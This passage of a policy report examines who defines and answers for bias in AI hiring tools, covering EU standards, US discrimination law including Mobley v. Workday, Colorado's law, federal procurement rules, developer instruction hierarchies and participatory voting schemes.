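The draft's published scope suggests that it will leave companies some choice. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project entry from the German standards body DIN, says that the standard covers the assessment and treatment of bias, including biases "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged against what they specified for the system. Read literally, this phrase comes close to the chooser claim, because it would exclude a skew that neither company objected to. But the phrase describes only part of the scope, and the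 Act still requires providers to deal with biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Napolitano's conclusion that companies keep considerable power over what counts as fair seems right for everything above that legal minimum.

Outsiders also cannot easily see who is writing the standard. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, quotes the Commission as saying that the committee's minutes "cannot be shared broadly with the general public" because of data protection and copyright. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman notes that the EU's highest court has recognised a public interest in seeing finished standards but has not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. The inquiry led to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*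 (2026), which the Ombudsman published on 27 November.

Once the standard is finished, a rejected applicant could read it and still be unable to find out whether employers, software vendors or equality campaigners had shaped it. This does not meet Wong's conditions for a fair procedure, which require a decision-maker to publish its reasons as well as its choice.

### Discrimination law as a minimum

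Discrimination law predates the AI Act and applies to developers and deployers however they define bias. Napolitano describes two cases about Facebook's job advertisements. After the campaign group Global Witness found a large gender gap in who saw the advertisements, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that the algorithm delivered them in a discriminatory way. France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Neither body needed an AI standard to reach its conclusion, but they cannot award damages, so anyone seeking compensation would still have to go to court.

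In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment discrimination based on race, sex, religion or national origin. This includes both deliberate discrimination and practices with an unequal effect, known as disparate impact. Once applicants show that a screening practice has such an effect, the employer must prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with a less unequal effect. So an employer can't defend a skewed ranking just by saying that it fits the employer's own definition of fairness.

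The same law also limits how an employer may correct a skew. Since 1991 it has barred employers from adjusting the results of employment tests, or using different pass marks, on the basis of race or sex. The encoding that ranks each group separately to guarantee demographic parity does something very similar. If a court treated a résumé score as a test, an employer using this encoding would probably break the law. A correction that applies the same change to everyone's record, such as removing a gender direction, is easier to defend.

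In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order changed who is likely to enforce the law but not the statute itself, and applicants can still sue.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether rejected job applicants can sue the company that made the hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been rejected every time. One rejection reportedly arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers made the decisions.

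In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley's case against Workday proceed. Title VII's definition of an employer includes an employer's agents, and the judge held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had handed over the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. A program that only sorted applicants as an employer directed, like a spreadsheet, would not make its vendor an agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

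These rulings determined what Mobley may try to prove, but did not decide whether the software discriminated. If the agency theory succeeds, a vendor could not avoid liability by leaving every setting to its customers, and the customers would remain liable too. A vendor and customer could agree by contract which of them reimburses the other, but they could not take away the applicant's claim.

The case also shows how a court might address an error that many employers share. Each of the hundred employers saw one unsuccessful candidate, and only Mobley saw the pattern. Because the vendor is the defendant, he can ask for evidence about all hundred employers at once.

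### Colorado's attempt to split the duties

A law Colorado passed in 2024 required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. A developer had to give deployers information about the system's data, limits and testing. A deployer had to assess the system's effects every year, tell people why it had decided against them, let them correct wrong data and, where feasible, offer an appeal to a human.

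Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of these duties, but only if they did not train the system on their own data. Much as in Europe, a small business that adapts the system takes on more responsibility. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it.

Colorado legislators later moved the start date from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to rewrite the law, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how to divide duties than as a guide to the state's current law.

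### The American government as a customer

A large customer can also define bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

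One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, which is inaccurate whatever one's politics. But the only ideology the order names as a dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion". A vendor can tell from this which kind of slant is most likely to lose it a contract, so the definition of neutrality contains a political judgement that another administration could replace with a different one.

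In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles. Vendors must supply documents such as usage policies and summaries of the model, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. The order discourages demands for model weights, so officials largely depend on what the vendor tells them and their own experience of the model.

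New contracts must also require the vendor to pay for removing the system if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles and did not fix the problem in time.

The order applies only to federal purchases, so a vendor could meet it with a separate version for the government. If maintaining two versions is too expensive, the vendor might give everyone the government's version. A term in one customer's contract would then work like a central standard, though the other customers would have had no say in it.

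### Disclosure before outcomes

Raman and colleagues propose dividing duties for general-purpose models between providers and deployers. Providers would study and disclose how their models behave, and deployers would test the models in context and disclose how they use them. The proposal sets no fairness target, such as a selection ratio of 80%.

The provider would first have to research how its choices affect later uses, including which biases survive fine-tuning. A provider that could not afford this would have to disclose enough for outsiders to do it. It would also have to disclose which organisations it supplies. Raman and colleagues warn that without that information, a provider and a deployer can each blame the other for a discriminatory result, and nobody can see whether the same fault affects the same people at several employers.

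Raman and colleagues do not currently ask providers to publish their training data or fine-tuning methods. Companies often treat these as secrets, and researchers don't yet know how to predict unfairness from them. The AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data. The experiments on bias transfer give some support to Raman and colleagues, since a base model's bias was often a poor guide to the bias of a system fine-tuned from it.

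A deployer would disclose how it uses the model, any changes it has made, how it personalises answers and which social groups its users belong to. It would also test the system in several ways, because each kind of test misses something. The recruitment agency could run old applications through the system before launch and monitor real shortlists afterwards. Artificial résumés that differ only in the name can isolate its effect, but only real applications show who loses interviews. The agency's staff can see more of the system than an outside auditor, but they also have more reason to overlook a problem.

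The proposal has a gap when applied to hiring. The users of a résumé screener are recruiters, so a breakdown of users by social group would leave out the applicants. Raman and colleagues clearly care about the people a system affects, but the disclosure rule would have to cover those people explicitly.

They also warn against exempting a system because a person oversees it, as New York City's law on automated hiring tools did, and cite studies finding that such oversight often fails to prevent bias. They would instead judge each system by how serious its decisions are, whether people can avoid or contest it, how many people it affects and which groups it harms. A small agency would do less testing than a large provider, because rules that only big companies can afford would strengthen those companies.

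Under this scheme the deployer still makes most fairness decisions, but auditors and regulators get more information to check them. The scheme largely leaves open who compensates an applicant. Raman and colleagues accept that disclosure does not guarantee accountability when people have no redress, so the scheme would have to work alongside discrimination law.

### A developer's limits and a deployer's settings

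Chatbot companies already use a layered arrangement. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, and then those from the person using it. (OpenAI calls the business a "developer", but it is the deployer in this report.) Many other behaviours are defaults, which the business or the user can change.

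Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly lets businesses, which it calls operators, adjust Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits. A debating-practice service, for example, could ask for one-sided arguments that Claude would normally balance. Users can adjust the defaults further within the operator's limits. But under the constitution, operators should not be able to turn Claude against the users it is serving, for example by having it illegally discriminate against them.

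Job applicants are usually not the users of a screening tool, so this protection does not clearly cover them. Claude is also supposed to weigh the interests of other people affected by its work, but this depends on the model's judgement rather than a fixed limit.

These schemes suit the disagreement over use quite well, because the historian and the recruiter can get different behaviour from one model while the developer rules out some uses for everyone. But the layers govern instructions, which did not reliably remove bias in the hiring experiments. They also give a deployer no access to the internal representation.

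The developer sets the limits and can change them. Because both documents are public, outsiders can test whether the models follow them, though only the developer can fully see how it applied them in training. An applicant has no contract with either company, so she can't enforce the documents. If she sues the deployer and wins, its chance of recovering the money from the developer depends on their contract, and suppliers' standard terms commonly cap their liability.

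### Giving affected people a vote

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried a different way of setting the limits, asking about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own, and the organisers turned those with wide support into a set of principles. About half of the ideas in these principles overlapped with the constitution Anthropic was then using.

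The organisers trained one small model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test covering nine characteristics, such as age, race and disability, and did about as well as the other on language and mathematics. This suggests that public input need not make a model worse. But the organisers chose whom to invite, removed some statements and rewrote others as training principles, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result. The participants were a cross-section of Americans, not people whom a particular system had rejected.

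Another project, WeBuildAI, gave a vote to people closer to the decision. Its researchers worked with a Pittsburgh food charity that had to choose where to send each donation. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each compared pairs of possible destinations, and a program used the answers to model each person's preferences. When a donation arrived, every model ranked the destinations and the program combined the rankings.

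It used a Borda count, which gives each option more points the higher a voter ranks it. Suppose the recruitment agency used this method to decide whether to keep, weaken or remove the link between "nurse" and "she". A voter's first choice would get two points, the second one and the third none.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that hire through the agency | Keep | Weaken | Remove |
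| Women applicants | Weaken | Keep | Remove |
| Men applicants | Remove | Weaken | Keep |

If each group's vote counts equally, "weaken" wins with four points, against three for "keep" and two for "remove". If the hospitals' vote counts three times because they pay the agency's fees, "keep" wins with seven points, against six for "weaken" and two for "remove". Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the outcome without changing anyone's vote. In the Pittsburgh project, the participants helped to set the weights, and the charity's staff got the largest weight.

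Hiring is harder to organise this way than food donations. The charity knew its volunteers and partners, while an agency doesn't know who will apply next year. A list of past applicants would leave out people who never applied because they expected rejection. A small group can also lose every vote, so applicants from a disadvantaged caste would gain little from a ballot if few other voters cared about caste.

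A vote also does not change who is liable. If the hospitals and most applicants voted to keep the link, and a court found that it unlawfully shut men out of nursing jobs, the agency could not use the vote as a defence.
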